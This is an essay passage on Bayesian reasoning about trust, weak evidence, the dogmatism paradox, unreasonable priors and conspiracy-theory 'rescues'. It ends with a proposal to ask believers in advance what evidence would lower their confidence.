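Most people learn about politics or medicine from testimony, and some of that testimony is about whom else to trust. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, model a listener whose trust in a source affects how much they believe its coverage, and the coverage affects that trust. The listener starts 60 per cent sure that the source is trustworthy. Each instalment is 80 per cent likely if the source is trustworthy and 20 per cent likely if it is not, so each one multiplies the odds that the source is trustworthy by four. The listener believes a rival that contradicts the source only as much as they disbelieve the source.

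| Instalments heard | Trust in the source | Belief in its coverage | Belief in the rival's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 86% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 96% | 78% | 22% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% | 21% |

The rival loses half its credibility even though the listener has heard nothing from it. If the source's coverage also seems more complete with each instalment, belief in the rival falls towards zero, and the listener stops treating facts that only the rival reports as evidence. Asher and Hunter add that repetition alone can produce this effect, but that is the listener's own mistake, and someone who noticed the repetition would stop at 86 per cent.

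Asher and Hunter's harder case is a source with an answer to everything, which they call argumentatively complete. A listener might try to check the source against general standards, such as whether its predictions come true. But the source also attacks those standards, and then whatever anyone offers in support of them. Asher and Hunter set up a game in which an investigator proposes better sources and reasons for trusting them, and the listener may refuse any proposal they have an argument against. Asher and Hunter prove that the investigator has no winning strategy. They give the example of people who were dying of Covid-19 and still denied having it.

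The proof depends on the listener's rule for refusing, which Asher and Hunter themselves call the weak link. They suggest that a listener should be wary of any source that presents itself as complete. Bayes's rule supports this advice. If a source would reply whether or not its story was true, the fact that it replied has a likelihood ratio of 1. The reply is evidence only if its content includes something the source would have struggled to say if its story were false.

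### Evidence too weak to notice

Contrary evidence can also be plentiful and undistorted while each piece of it is very weak. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, gives the example of a belief common among maternity nurses, that more babies are born at full moon. Suppose a ward averages ten births a day and comes under strain above twelve. A nurse wants to know whether a full moon raises births by a fifth or has no effect.

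A full-moon day with twenty births is 4.4 times as probable if the effect is real. The strongest evidence a single day can provide against the effect is a full-moon day without strain, which is only 1.31 times as probable if there is no effect. That is just over one deciban, about the smallest weight of evidence that Good thought people could perceive. A nurse who ignores evidence that weak will count the strained full-moon days and nothing against the effect, and will come to believe in it whether or not it exists.

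The weak evidence is enough if someone adds it up. On Compte's figures, a typical year without any effect has about 28 calm full-moon days and eight strained ones, which favour "no effect" by roughly 18 to 1. Compte accordingly finds that judging evidence in large batches reduces the bias. Finer records would also help, because "no strain" covers both a day with twelve births and a day with five. A full-moon day with five births is 2.6 times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one, which a nurse might notice.

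Compte thinks that because people have limited memory, filtering out weak evidence improves their judgement on most questions, where strong evidence can turn up on either side. His nurse goes wrong because she cannot adjust the filter for each question. This gives some support to Fatollahi's defence of setting weak reports aside, but the defence fails on questions where strong evidence cannot turn up on both sides.

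### May someone who knows ignore the evidence?

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke described an argument for ignoring all contrary evidence, which philosophers call the dogmatism paradox. Suppose a student knows that her bicycle is outside the library. Any evidence that the bicycle is gone supports something false and is therefore misleading. She can work this out, so she knows it, and nobody should be swayed by evidence they know to be misleading. It seems to follow that once she knows something, she may disregard everything that counts against it.

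Gilbert Harman, who published the puzzle in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. At first, the student knows that any report that the bicycle has gone would be misleading. Once a friend tells her it has gone, she no longer knows that it is there, so she no longer knows that the report is misleading and has no right to ignore it.

Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that the bicycle is there. Her friend would report it missing nine times in ten if it had gone, and once in a hundred if it had not. Before hearing from her friend, she should be 99.1 per cent sure that "either my friend won't report it missing, or the report will be wrong", mostly because she expects no report. Once the report comes, her confidence in the same claim should fall to 52 per cent. The philosopher Roy Sorensen called this junk knowledge, because a person loses it when it would become useful.

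Neither answer helps a student who is 100 per cent sure about the bicycle. She stays at 100 per cent after the report, so Kripke's argument holds in her case. Anyone who thinks that knowing something means giving it a probability of 1 therefore still faces the paradox, which is another reason to follow Cromwell's rule.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if evidence takes no time or money to examine, someone who examines it before making a decision should expect to do at least as well as they would without it. Ignoring evidence can make sense when examining it takes time, but a strong belief alone doesn't justify ignoring it.

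### Can a prior be unreasonable?

Subjective Bayesians such as Savage and Bruno de Finetti saw no principled way to show that one consistent prior is better than another. On their view, someone who begins 99 per cent sure of a falsehood and then updates correctly has done nothing wrong. Brody reaches much the same conclusion about people who still thought the 2020 election was rigged.

On this view, even bad updating is hard to prove. Shaffer (2019), in *Explaining Evidence Denial as Motivated Pragmatically Rational Epistemic Irrationality*, imagines Jane, who is committed to the false belief that childhood vaccines raise the risk of autism. She learns of many reliable studies against it, dismisses them as fraud by drug companies, and remains as confident as before. Shaffer says she looks irrational by the usual standard of consistency and updating. But if Jane already thought such studies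 were equally probable whether or not vaccines were harmful, her confidence should not change. Any charge of irrationality would then have to concern her earlier beliefs about drug companies.

Shaffer's own explanation is that belonging to a group of like-minded people matters more to Jane than being right. Keeping the belief is then practically reasonable, though not as a response to evidence. He expects her to change her mind only when the belief does her more harm than good, and recommends pointing out or creating social disadvantages to holding it. That might change her mind, but it would work equally well on someone whose belief was true.

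Objective Bayesians, who call some priors unreasonable, can appeal to known frequencies as well as to an even spread of probability. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) discusses a forward-looking alternative, which judges a prior by its results, for instance by whether the resulting beliefs would converge to the truth. This standard rules out a prior of zero on a true claim, but it gives little reason to reject a prior of one in 10,000, because beliefs that start there would eventually converge to the truth.

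Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, apply Strevens's formula for sharing blame to conspiracy theories. Someone who believes that Princess Diana is alive can dismiss pictures of her funeral by supposing a cover-up. Poth and Dolega argue that this reasoning can follow Bayes's rule, and that if the believer is irrational, the fault is more likely to lie in their starting assumptions than in their updating. People who suspected a conspiracy behind the Watergate break-in also explained away President Nixon's denials as a cover-up, and the Oval Office tapes later confirmed that they were right.

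Poth and Dolega use track records to separate the good cases from the bad. Newton's theory had a long record of success when Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain its failure to predict the orbit of Uranus. The theory that Bill Gates planned the Covid-19 pandemic has no such record, so, following Strevens, they call the claim that he faked the photograph of his own vaccination a "desperate rescue."

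The formula also limits how far a rescue can protect a theory. Suppose a believer is 70 per cent sure of the Gates theory and 95 per cent sure that, even if the theory is true, medical staff would not help to stage such a photograph. Seeing the photograph should then reduce confidence in the theory to 10 per cent. If the believer was only 30 per cent sure that staff would not help, confidence should fall only to 62 per cent. Someone who trusted medical staff until the photograph appeared, and then kept the theory at 70 per cent, has broken Bayes's rule. But a person who never trusted them can stay at 70 per cent without breaking it, and Poth and Dolega can object only that this distrust does not match the staff's actual record.

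They add that repeated rescues must eventually defeat a theory, but this is true only if each rescue lowers the theory's probability. A general belief that the authorities fake whatever they need to could predict the evidence so well that the probability falls by almost nothing.

There is more room for criticism than the subjective view suggests, because most priors rest on earlier evidence. Getting from even odds to 99 to 1 takes a little over four independent reports that each favour the belief by three to one, so it is fair to ask a believer what that evidence was. Some people will have forgotten, which Schwarz thinks may be acceptable. But someone who heard one rumour from five friends and counted it five times has made a mistake in updating that even the strictest subjective Bayesian can criticise. Brody's verdict is therefore correct about the step from prior to posterior, but it leaves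 open whether the voters formed their priors properly.

### Naming the evidence in advance

An onlooker often cannot tell whether someone is updating correctly from a strong prior or has stopped responding to evidence, because one report may barely change the belief in either case. One test is to ask the person beforehand what evidence would lower their confidence, and by how much.

Before looking at evidence, a Bayesian should expect to end up, on average, at the probability they started with, so if one result would raise the belief, another must be able to lower it. Suppose a voter puts the chance of fraud at 47 per cent, and would move to 100 per cent if a recount exposed fraud and to 18 per cent if it came back clean. For these outcomes to average 47 per cent, the voter must think there is about a 35 per cent chance that the recount will expose fraud. Someone who says that exposure would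 prove fraud but that a clean recount would mean nothing is inconsistent, and a questioner can discover this before the recount begins.

The answer should include an amount, because "I would be a little less sure" fits almost any reaction. It should also name a source, because a listener who has learned to distrust every outlet but one may agree that a certain fact would be damaging but be unable to name anyone they would trust to report it. For a question like the nurse's, the answer needs to be a tally over a fixed period, because no single day will seem to matter. The doctor should name a result that would count against both hypotheses, such as a recovery rate far from both 50 and 80 per cent.

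Asking before the result is in matters because afterwards it is easy to invent an explanation that saves the belief, as Le Verrier did with Vulcan. Asking early may also change how people respond, as it did for a while in Lilley and Wheaton's experiment.

Passing the test does not make a prior reasonable. Someone who starts at odds of 9,999 to 1 against a claim can truthfully say that nine independent reports, each favouring it three to one, would change their mind, but they may have no good reason for those starting odds. Failing the test is not conclusive either, since nobody can list every kind of evidence that might turn up. Pennycook and Rand asked Trump voters about only two events, a defeat in court and a concession. Some of the 40 per cent whom neither would have persuaded might have named another, such as a hand recount run by people they trusted.
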